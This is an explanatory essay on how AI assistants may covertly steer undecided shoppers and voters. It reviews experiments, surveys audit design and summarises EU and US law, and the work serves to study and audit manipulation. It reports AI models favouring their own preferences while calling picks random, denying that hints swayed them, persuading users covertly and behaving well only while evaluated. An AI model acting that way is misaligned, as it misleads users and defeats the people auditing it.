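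The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher, whereas an unbiased model would pick each activity about half the time regardless of its ratings. They did so even when they could check a computer clock, which would have let them choose by chance, for example by taking the first activity if the number of seconds was even.

The models mostly told the user that the pick was random. In some of these cases, the reasoning a model wrote before answering showed that it was choosing its favourite on purpose.

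A biased pick does almost no harm to someone who is truly indifferent. The models also tended to be biased against activities that were morally controversial or could harm the user, so part of the bias may be in the user's interest. But even a small bias can change what many people do. If an assistant chose hiking 55% of the time instead of 50%, 50,000 of every million people who followed its picks would go hiking because of the bias.

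Betley and colleagues call this value leakage, meaning that a model's values influence an answer in a way the user would not want. The leakage is covert if someone who believes what the model says would think the answer was unbiased. Their other tests compare prompts that differ in one detail that should not affect the answer, much as a tester could change which watchmaker is paying.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Result | What the models disclosed |
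|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | The pair of activities | Many models favoured activities they had rated higher | Mostly called the pick random |
| Chance that the AI bubble bursts | The company in which the user might invest | Claude gave a lower chance for Anthropic, its maker, than for OpenAI. GPT showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google | Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased |
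| Research on whether interesting work matters | The company offering the user a duller job | Similar to the investment test | Mostly nothing, though Claude Fable 5 often mentioned a conflict of interest |
| Grading texts | The AI model named as the writer | Higher marks for texts labelled as the work of more capable models | Mostly no sign that the labels mattered |
| Estimating a quantity | Whether a high or a low answer sent money to a good cause | Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause | Claude often claimed to be unbiased, while Qwen and Gemini often explained their aim |

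One example from the last test shows how a model can reach a biased answer through steps that each look reasonable. The user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that an estimate below 40 million would send a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, then revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mainly by reducing the number of spots per giraffe from 450 to 300. It repeatedly described its estimate as honest. Someone who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect bias.

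Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small and that some of the tasks were artificial. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair basis for comparing different companies' models. A model that shows no bias may have no preference between the outcomes. Because the tests did not vary whether the user had a preference, they don't measure whether models are more biased when the user is undecided.

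### Advice on how to vote

A chatbot's lean matters more when the user is choosing a candidate. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The story cites a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year, in which about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, but the figure covers all kinds of information, not just elections.

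A recommended candidate may be the one who best fits what the voter asked for, so a recommendation alone is not evidence of bias. The Dutch data protection authority tested for bias more directly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots the political views of invented voters and asked which party suited them. More than half the time, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs.

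These invented voters had no party but did have opinions on the issues, so the authority could check the advice against each party's positions. That check isn't possible when a voter states no views, and any party the assistant then recommends must reflect something other than the voter's stated preferences. The test involved no real voters, so it doesn't show how many would have followed the advice.

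Bias can come from outside the company that makes the assistant. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes political campaigns that are learning how to shape what chatbots say about their candidates. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, said that candidates have "more control than they realize" over these answers. This is one campaign technologist's opinion, not a measurement. If Haines is right, a voter could mistake an answer that a campaign helped to shape for the assistant's own summary.

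People may also be less likely to challenge an assistant than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI may therefore have seen little point in arguing.

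Frantzi and colleagues found a small shift after conversations with an assistant that had no side to argue. Taken with the result above, this suggests that a model's leanings can influence its users. But Tomaino's participants all had a position to defend, and Ben, who has none, might argue as little with a human adviser as with an assistant.

### What people look up after a recommendation

Ben's question also appears at the start of *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026). Someone asks ChatGPT which running watch to buy, and it answers "Garmin, Coros, or Polar." Iannelli and Ai studied whether people then look for the brands in the answer. They matched browsing records from a panel of people in two English-speaking markets, who had agreed to share them, with the same people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

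The main analysis covers people who, in the week before the answer, had not searched for the recommended brand, visited its website or looked at its products on a retailer's site. The researchers then checked whether these people did any of those things in the week after the answer.

Some of them would have done so anyway. To estimate how many, the researchers looked at the same person and brand in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. They call these weeks placebo windows because the later recommendation can't have affected what people did in them. The estimated effect is the rate in the week after the answer minus the average rate in the three placebo windows.

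| What people did within a week | Placebo windows | After a recommendation | Difference | Difference after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

A recommendation had two to three times the effect of a passing mention. Still, about 93% of recommendations did not lead to a search for the brand within a week.

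Ben asked about watches because he wants one, so he would probably search for watch brands more this week than last month even if the assistant had not replied. The placebo windows can't rule out this explanation for the rise, so Iannelli and Ai compared the recommended brand with rival brands that did not appear in the same answer. If Ben's interest in watches explains the rise, he should look up those rival brands more too.

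In this comparison, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for recommended brands but only 0.6 points for rivals the assistant didn't name. Visits to the brands' own sites rose by 2.7 points for recommended brands and 0.3 points for rivals. The difference was less certain for retailers' pages, where the rises were 0.8 and 0.3 points and the margins of error overlapped.

The comparison assumes that interest in watches would raise searches for every brand by a similar amount. The researchers found almost no correlation between the size of the effect and how well known a brand was, measured by Wikipedia page views. The effect should have been larger for famous brands if it arose because assistants tend to recommend them and shoppers would be more likely to look them up anyway.

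Alternatively, a friend may have told Ben about Garmin that morning, which led him both to ask about watches and to search for the brand. To partly address this, the researchers looked only at recommendations in which the assistant, not the user, brought up the brand. Searches still rose by 3.4 points, site visits by 2.2 and visits to retailers' pages by 0.7. But Ben could have had the friend's tip in mind without typing the name, and Iannelli and Ai accept that only a randomised experiment could rule this out.

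They also checked people who had not looked up any other brand in the same category during the previous week. These made up 92% of the cases, and the results were nearly the same. Many may have been early in choosing, like Ben, but some could have researched in shops or by asking friends.

The order of the brands in the answer made little difference. Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand named, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for those named later. This fits the Princeton book experiment, in which being placed first in the chat had only a small effect. People rarely clicked on links in the answer and typically searched for the brand's name instead, so the brand's own records would show the visit as coming from Google, not the assistant.

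The rise in searches was 6.6 points among ChatGPT users and 1.5 among Gemini users. However, people who used both assistants responded about equally to each, so the gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of users. ChatGPT users seem to look things up more in general, whether or not those things are for sale. In April 2026, a fault in ChatGPT's training caused it to mention fantasy creatures in unrelated conversations, and its users were about three times as likely as Gemini users to search for a creature that their assistant had mentioned.

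### Existing customers and obscure brands

The study found no clear effect on existing customers, which seems at first to support the idea that people without a prior preference are easier to influence. Iannelli and Ai counted people as existing customers if they had visited the brand's site or its pages at a retailer 29 to 56 days before the assistant's answer. In the three days after an assistant mentioned the brand, these customers visited its site at a rate 4.7 percentage points above the placebo windows. But the rate had been nearly as high in the three days before the mention, so the increase afterward was only about 0.4 points.

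Many of these customers were probably asking about something they already owned. The researchers' example is a question about a case for a Samsung phone. Ignoring this would mean crediting the assistant with visits that had started before it replied.

The 0.4 points for existing customers can't be compared directly with the 2.4 points for people with no recent contact, because the 2.4 covers seven days after a recommendation and the 0.4 covers three days after a mention of any kind. A somewhat fairer comparison is with passing mentions, which raised site visits by 1.1 points over seven days among people with no recent contact. The 0.4 figure comes without a margin of error, and existing customers received too few recommendations to estimate their effect reliably.

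Recent browsing is also a rough measure of preference. Ana might have settled on a brand after borrowing a friend's watch, without looking it up online, and the study would count her as having had no contact with it. Someone else might visit the brand's site every day because they can't decide between it and a rival.

If people who know less about their options are easier to influence, recommendations should have more effect for obscure brands. The data showed no reliable sign of this, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. But the measure of familiarity, Wikipedia page views, reflects how well known a brand is to the public, not whether the person who asked had heard of it.

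Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how people move from AI answers to brands' websites, so they have a commercial interest in finding an effect. They do not disclose the panel's size, which they treat as commercially sensitive, but they give margins of error of 3.1 to 5.5 points for searches and 0.3 to 1.7 points for retailers' pages. The records contain no purchases. They also exclude anything people did in an app or a shop, so the true influence could be larger than the figures suggest.

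The study also does not test for steering. The assistants may have recommended these brands because they suited the user, in which case good advice should lead to a search afterwards. The study does provide evidence that people with no recent interest in a brand will follow up a recommendation, which a hidden sponsor would need them to do.

A company could run the randomised test by having its assistant recommend a brand chosen at random from several equally suitable ones. If the company first recorded whether each user already had a brand in mind, it could also compare people like Ana and Ben.

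### Advice about what to do with a belief

People can have a settled opinion about the facts and still not know what to do about them. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied this in a randomised experiment on about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. One group learned the rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

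Most people asked about their household budget, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation had little effect on their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it or their understanding of economic concepts. As in the flood-barrier experiment, measuring only beliefs would have missed most of the assistant's influence.

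Nobody had told the assistant to make people spend less for a sponsor's benefit, and cutting back may well be sensible for someone worried about rising prices. But if an assistant gives nearly everyone the same advice, people without a plan may end up with similar plans. The experiment assigned people to have the conversation, so it can't show how many would have asked for this advice on their own.

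### Eight weeks of hidden political arguments

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports the most direct test of covert political influence in ordinary use. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion.** People used a specially built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view that the person had held at the start, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
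- **Open persuasion.** People used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.
- **Control.** People used the ordinary chatbot only.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. With about a thousand people in each group, the smaller shift could easily be due to chance.

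Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. That is a fair conclusion about how much influence people meet in everyday use, but the result may have occurred either because the hidden arguments were weak or because the policy rarely came up.

The average includes people who never mentioned the policy to the chatbot, so the small shift could reflect either low exposure to hidden arguments or low susceptibility to them. If the policy came up with one person in ten, and a hidden argument worked as well as the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the policy came up with everyone, hidden arguments had only about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

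The truth may lie in between. In the book experiment, telling the assistant to hide its intent roughly halved its influence. If hiding intent had the same effect here, the policy would have had to come up in about one in five people's conversations to produce the observed average. The open conversation also took place after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an argument made in the first week.

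The chatbot argued against views people already held, so the experiment did not directly test undecided users. Some participants may have held their views only weakly. If opinions on the policy followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move at most about 14% of people from one side to the other. The 21 points for the open conversation exceed that, which suggests that many people were close to the middle, although the yes-or-no question may also have been easier to influence than the other measures of attitude.

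If many of them did have weak views, the tiny effect of hidden persuasion is somewhat reassuring about people who are undecided on a policy and seldom discuss it. It is less reassuring about undecided people who ask the assistant for help, such as a voter who wants both sides of a ballot measure explained or a runner who wants to know which watch to buy. These users raise the topic themselves, often shortly before they decide.

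### Why large laboratory effects are hard to find in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI has shown in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Much of the evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

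This rules out a very large effect, but not a modest one. If the advertisements had gained Republicans a point, an unrelated swing away from them could have hidden it. An AI-generated advertisement also has little in common with the conversations in the experiments, since the voter can't ask it questions or raise objections.

Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters provide a closer comparison. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes these campaigns as using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. The low response rate is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to start a conversation than of what happens in one.

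Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a similar explanation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to compete for their time. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

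Several findings, however, suggest that AI can influence people when it has their attention. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI therefore influenced what people did as well as the opinions they reported, though these people had agreed to take part in a study.

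An experiment on the forum Reddit comes closer to everyday life. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that AI-written comments changed people's minds more often than human ones, and that the users did not know about the AI. But the experiment took place in ChangeMyView, a group where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. These users already had an opinion and were unusually willing to read arguments against it, so the experiment supports Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle.

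AI may have a useful but limited advantage over older methods, even when the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 using traditional campaign methods, a saving of a quarter to a half.

According to Huxiu's commentary, even a small effect per conversation could give AI companies great power if people come to use assistants as their single starting point for search, shopping and political information. It adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

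This objection is particularly relevant to undecided users. Tadepalli's essay covers political and social media persuasion, and leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Tadepalli attributes the strong laboratory results to participants giving the AI their attention, trusting it by default and probably not holding their beliefs very strongly. Ben fits that description when he asks about watches. Scarce attention limits a campaign that wants to reach him, but not an assistant he has chosen to consult.

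The effects on shopping also look much smaller in everyday use than in experiments. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 41 percentage points in the Princeton experiment, but real recommendations raised visits to retailers' pages by only 1 point. This is largely because everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, while most people who ask an assistant about a product don't visit a retailer's page for it that week.

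The gap narrows in the logit model, which accounts for how rare an action is to begin with. An increase from 0.8% to 1.8% corresponds to a push of about 0.8. The rise in visits to brands' own sites gives about 0.6, and the rise in searches about 1.0. In the book experiment, the push was 0.4 for first place in the chat and 1.0 for concealed persuasion. The comparison is rough, because looking up a brand takes less commitment than choosing a product, and some of the rise in everyday use may come from existing interest. But it means the small percentages in the browsing records are not good evidence that real users are hard to influence.

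## Which users audits should cover first

An audit is a structured test of how an AI system behaves towards its users. Audits cost money, especially when they involve human volunteers, so a company or regulator has to choose which users to cover first. Audits should cover undecided shoppers and voters early, mainly because there are probably so many of them. This holds even if they are no easier to sway than anyone else. Children and people in crisis may need to come before them, because a single bad decision can harm them far more.

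### A rule for setting priorities

One way to compare groups is to multiply four numbers:

priority = conversations × shift in choice × share unnoticed × harm per changed choice

The shift is the effect of steering in percentage points, and the share unnoticed is the proportion of changed choices in which the user didn't realise what had happened. Harm is relative to a poorly chosen watch, which counts as 1. All the figures in this table are invented:

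| Group | Conversations | Shift | Unnoticed | Hidden changes | Harm per change | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided shoppers | 1,000,000 | 15 points | 90% | 135,000 | 1 | 135,000 |
| Decided shoppers | 200,000 | 3 points | 70% | 4,200 | 1 | 4,200 |
| People in crisis | 20,000 | 10 points | 90% | 1,800 | 100 | 180,000 |

The people in crisis account for far fewer hidden changes than the undecided shoppers, but audits should cover them first if each change does them 100 times as much harm. At 75 times, the two groups would have equal priority.

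Now suppose that undecided shoppers are just as easy to sway as decided ones and just as likely to notice. With a shift of 3 points and 70% of changes unnoticed, they would still account for 21,000 hidden changes, five times as many as the decided shoppers, because they have five times as many conversations. An auditor therefore doesn't have to wait until researchers know whether undecided people are more susceptible. The number of conversations matters just as much, and a company can estimate it from its own records.

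People who notice steering are not always protected from it, but they can complain. Steering that goes unnoticed may never be discovered without an audit, so the rule for choosing which users to audit first should include the share of steering that goes unnoticed.

The rule assumes that the assistant tries to steer every group equally often. If it doesn't, the auditor should also multiply by the share of each group's conversations that contain steering. The rule also treats many small harms as equal to one severe harm, which some regulators will reject. As a minimum, they could test every type of question where one changed choice could make someone lose their health, home or savings, whatever the total harm.

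### Undecided about what?

People are undecided about particular questions, and they can make up their minds within a single conversation. Ana knows which watch she wants but may have no idea which pension to choose. In the election experiments, some people who preferred one candidate were unsure whether to vote at all. A company therefore can't list its undecided users the way it might list users under 18.

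Audits should therefore sample requests rather than users. A company could randomly sample real requests and sort them by subject, such as shopping, health, money and voting. Within each subject, it could separate requests that name a preferred option from those that give only requirements ("under $200, with maps") and those that give neither. This would show how common each kind of request is without requiring the company to profile anyone.

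Requests don't always reveal what users prefer. Ana might already have chosen a watch and ask an open question to see whether the assistant recommends it. But an assistant that knows nothing else about her can adapt only to what she has written, so tests of its behavior should vary the stated preference. Her real preference affects how she responds to the answer, and auditors would have to ask her what it is.

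### Children, people in distress and other rival priorities

There is a strong case for audits to cover children first. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, children's stage of development limits their ability to judge the intentions behind an AI system's behaviour, and they are more likely than adults to become attached to the system. Changes to a child's habits or values may also last longer than the effects of a bad purchase. These are reasons to expect that children are more easily influenced and more seriously harmed, but the guidelines do not measure how much more AI influences children than adults.

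The main reason for audits to cover people in distress first is the potential harm. Someone choosing between calling a doctor and waiting has much more at stake than Ben does. The assistant may also behave worse towards people in distress. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

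Heavy users have more conversations, so any steering can affect them repeatedly. A group total doesn't show this, because a thousand changed choices could mean one each for a thousand people or a hundred each for ten. Some heavy users may also be less likely to notice steering. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven situations. Participants readily spotted commercial motives and false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and long-windedness, especially if they relied on AI and doubted their own judgement. The study is too small to estimate how common such misses are, and relying on AI is not the same as using it often or being isolated.

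The evidence is mixed on whether people who know little about AI are easier to influence. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on manipulative website designs in which less educated people were more susceptible to subtle tricks, although many others fell for them too. Education is only loosely related to knowing how AI works. Playing a game about how language models work made people harder to persuade, but in Aldahoul and colleagues' political experiment, familiarity with the models made no reliable difference.

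Audits can easily overlook differences between countries. Akbulut and colleagues compared results from India with those from Britain and the United States, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. An audit that recruits only Americans could therefore miss problems that occur elsewhere, or find problems that are less common there.

These groups overlap with undecided users. One teenager may ask which diet to try without having a preference, while another has already chosen a dangerous diet. An audit of advice to teenagers should test both cases, because an assistant that handles one safely may fail on the other.

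I suggest starting with questions about health, safety and money where covert influence could cause severe harm, including those asked by children and people in distress. Shopping and voting questions from undecided users would come next, because there are so many of them. This order applies mainly to trials with people, since tests with simulated users are cheap enough to cover most groups at once. Trials with people also have ethical limits. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in an experiment, so nobody should test whether an assistant can talk a person in crisis out of getting help. For those users, auditors will have to rely on simulations and reviews of real conversations.

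### Do indifferent people lose anything?

One objection is that undecided users have little to lose, since it hardly matters which of two watches the assistant recommends to someone who would be equally happy with either.

The logit model partly supports this objection. If a push of 0.8 units of utility makes someone switch watches, they preferred the other watch by at most 0.8 units. Their loss is therefore small if they had judged both watches correctly.

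But Ben rates the two watches equally because he doesn't know that one has poor maps, and he may discover on his first trail run that he cares a lot about maps. His loss depends on how well each watch suits him, and that difference could be much larger than 0.8. An audit should therefore record what people know as well as what they prefer, and give less weight to changed choices among people who understand the options and still have no preference.

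Even an indifferent buyer can lose money if steering lets the seller charge more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this for AI models that choose products on a customer's behalf. They gave each model two closely matched products and added a one-sentence sales message to one description, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The strongest of the six messages offset a 21.4% higher price. A buyer who likes two $200 watches equally would then pay about $43 more for one of them with no added benefit.

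Steering also harms rival sellers. If it moves 135,000 sales to the sponsor, rival watchmakers lose those sales even if their watches are better, and they have a reason to spend money on influencing assistants instead of improving their products. Buecheler and colleagues cite research on sellers who planted text on web pages to make AI search assistants promote their products. As more sellers did this, assistants recommended all of the products less often.

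An indifferent voter may lose nothing by voting for either candidate, but the result affects everyone else. The harm per changed vote should therefore include the effect on other people, so voters' indifference is a poor reason to audit voting questions last.

### How to run the audit

An audit can first test the assistant with written requests and then test its effect on people. For the running watches, it could work like this:

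1. **Write the same request with different preferences.** One version says "I need a running watch." Others say that the user is leaning towards watch A or has decided on it, and two more do the same for watch B. The budget and everything else stay the same.
2. **Swap the favoured option.** Run all five versions with no sponsor, with A's maker as the sponsor and with B's maker as the sponsor. That makes 15 combinations. A hundred fresh conversations for each would take 1,500 conversations.
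3. **Record more than the recommendation.** Note which questions the assistant asks, how it describes the watch it doesn't favour, and whether it mentions the sponsor.
4. **Compare the results by preference.** Check how much each sponsor changes the assistant's behaviour towards users with no preference, a weak one and a strong one.
5. **Repeat the test with people.** Record their preferences first, then randomly assign them to the assistant with no sponsor, with A's maker or with B's maker.

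Swapping the sponsor in both directions matters because an assistant can look balanced and still be easier to tilt one way. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five model families in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The models made choices such as which of two groups of people to save, first without a hint, then with a hint favouring one group, and then with a matching hint for the other. On two of the three sets of questions, the hints pushed the model significantly further one way than the other in about 40% of the cases that had looked neutral without a hint. On the third set the figure was about 9%, partly because neutrality was harder to define there.

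Some hints had the opposite of their intended effect. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about a sample of these cases, 78% of the time the models recognised the hint but denied that it had affected their choice. Auditors should therefore compare what the assistant does under each sponsor, rather than rely on asking it whether the sponsor influenced it.

A ceiling effect can also hide differences. The assistant might recommend the sponsor's watch to nearly every user who has no preference, whether the instruction is mild or aggressive. Buecheler and colleagues had this problem with six of their sales messages, which each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, even though the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An auditor could borrow their method and raise the price of the sponsor's watch until the assistant recommends it only half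 the time. If that takes a 20% increase for Ben and 5% for Ana, the assistant favors the sponsor over the user more strongly when the user has no preference.

The auditor should also vary which watch comes first in any list they give the assistant. Buecheler and colleagues found that models often favour the first option. When the researchers swapped the order, this bias averaged out to a 50% choice rate, which can look like indifference.

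These tests show what the assistant does, but only trials with people can show how many accept its recommendation. Several days before the conversation, participants should rate the good and bad points of each watch separately, say how sure they are and answer a few questions about what they know. The gap makes it less likely that the questions will create a preference just before the conversation. Afterwards, researchers should record what people choose with real money and, before revealing the sponsor, ask what they noticed. A few weeks later, they could offer a free exchange. If more people in the sponsored groups swap their watch, that is evidence of harm.

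An outside auditor may not be able to change the assistant's hidden instructions, so the most informative version of this audit needs the company's cooperation. The test requests should also look like ordinary ones. The European Commission's guidelines describe a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. Auditors could check for this by comparing test conversations with a sample of real ones.

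### Why comparing groups takes so many people

An experiment large enough to show that steering works can be far too small to show whether it works better on undecided people. Researchers measure the average effect by comparing two halves of the sample, one with steering and one without. To compare undecided and decided people, they have to split each half again. Each of the four resulting groups is half as large, so its result varies more by chance, and the comparison combines the chance variation from all four.

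If N is the total number of people and σ is how much individual results vary, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to chance, are:

average effect: 2σ/√N

difference between the groups' effects: 4σ/√N

The second is twice as large. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. Here is what that means when about half of the people choose the sponsor's watch and researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

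| What researchers want to detect | Example | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | Everyone pooled | About 800 |
| A 10-point difference between groups | 15 points for undecided people, 5 for decided people | About 3,100 |
| A 5-point difference between groups | 12.5 points for undecided people, 7.5 for decided people | About 12,500 |

The middle figure assumes equal numbers of undecided and decided people. If researchers instead sampled conversations at random from those of the shoppers in the priority example, only one in six people would be decided, and the study would need about 5,600 people. Researchers should therefore recruit extra people from the smaller group.

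Putting people in the wrong group also increases the number of people an audit needs. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, a true 10-point difference appears as 6 points, and detecting it takes about 8,700 people, split equally between the groups. Asking careful questions about preferences beforehand may therefore be a cheaper way to improve an audit than recruiting more people.

By the same arithmetic, earlier experiments with a few hundred people that found no difference between decided and undecided users often ruled out only a very large one. Conversations with simulated users are much cheaper than human trials, so auditors can run thousands to find the questions where an assistant treats the two groups most differently, then run human trials on those questions.

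### What company tests measure

Google DeepMind's manipulation tests are a useful comparison because the company has published its methods. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks with critical capability levels, which mark when a model may be able to cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas, alongside cyberattacks, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

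This approach focuses on severe harm, so it gives most weight to one factor in the priority rule, the harm of each change. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and says it covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. A sponsor that sells slightly worse watches to a million people could score highly on the rule but fall far below the company's threshold.

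The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which supplied the methods for testing Gemini 3 Pro, measured more than extreme cases. They covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Besides recording opinions, the researchers asked people to act on them, for example by signing a petition, or by giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. (The supplements and the organisations were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

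The investment and health tasks used products nobody could have known, so any preference participants had was newly formed, but participants were not equally easy to influence in both tasks. In the investment task, the model changed more minds than the information cards did, whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics, and it also affected whether people invested their bonus. In the health task, it changed more minds than the cards only when told to use those tactics, and it had no detectable effect on what people did. The tasks differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much a prior preference protects people.

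The sample was large overall but split across nine studies, each with about 370 people per condition. Each study had just about enough people to detect an average effect of 10 points, but far too few to compare the effect on decided and undecided people. Pooling the studies would help, provided the analysis accounted for differences between countries and subjects.

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. Any company that already asks people their opinions before a conversation could report results separately for people with no, weak and strong preferences. Google DeepMind's tests would also need a control group that reads balanced information instead of slanted cards.

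### What the law covers in late 2026

None of the main laws in the European Union or the United States treats undecided users as a protected group. Some still cover hidden steering that affects them:

| Law | What it targets | Groups it singles out | Would it cover Ben's watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | People vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
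| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Practices likely to distort a consumer's decision | People vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity | Probably, if the company hides the deal |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Deceptive or unfair business practices | None by name, though the group a practice targets matters | Probably, if the company hides the deal |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks to society from very large online services | Children, among others | Only indirectly, through the company's risk assessment |

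Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission says loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would exclude being undecided. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques.

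That ban fits parts of Ben's case well. The guidelines list misdirection, which includes drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content, and an assistant that asks only about battery life comes close to that. The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended to manipulate anyone, but the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The number of people affected counts towards this, but the effect on each person must also be significant. Steering buyers to 135,000 slightly worse watches would therefore probably not qualify, though hidden steering towards a ruinous investment might.

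The guidelines call for reading these bans narrowly because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the same guidelines, ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. In June 2026, the European Parliament announced changes that simplified the law and banned "nudifier" apps while keeping the law's main provisions (*AI Act*, 2026).

EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant", which may not describe someone buying a first running watch. But even a well-informed shopper can't know about a secret deal, so the law could protect Ben without recognising him as vulnerable. It also bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, and a chat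 answer that ranks watches for a fee looks much the same.

The directive may soon be replaced. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would turn the directive's substance into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Domínguez de Olazábal writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal covers AI agents acting for consumers, but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues leave open in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) whether it would adequately protect people who use such agents.

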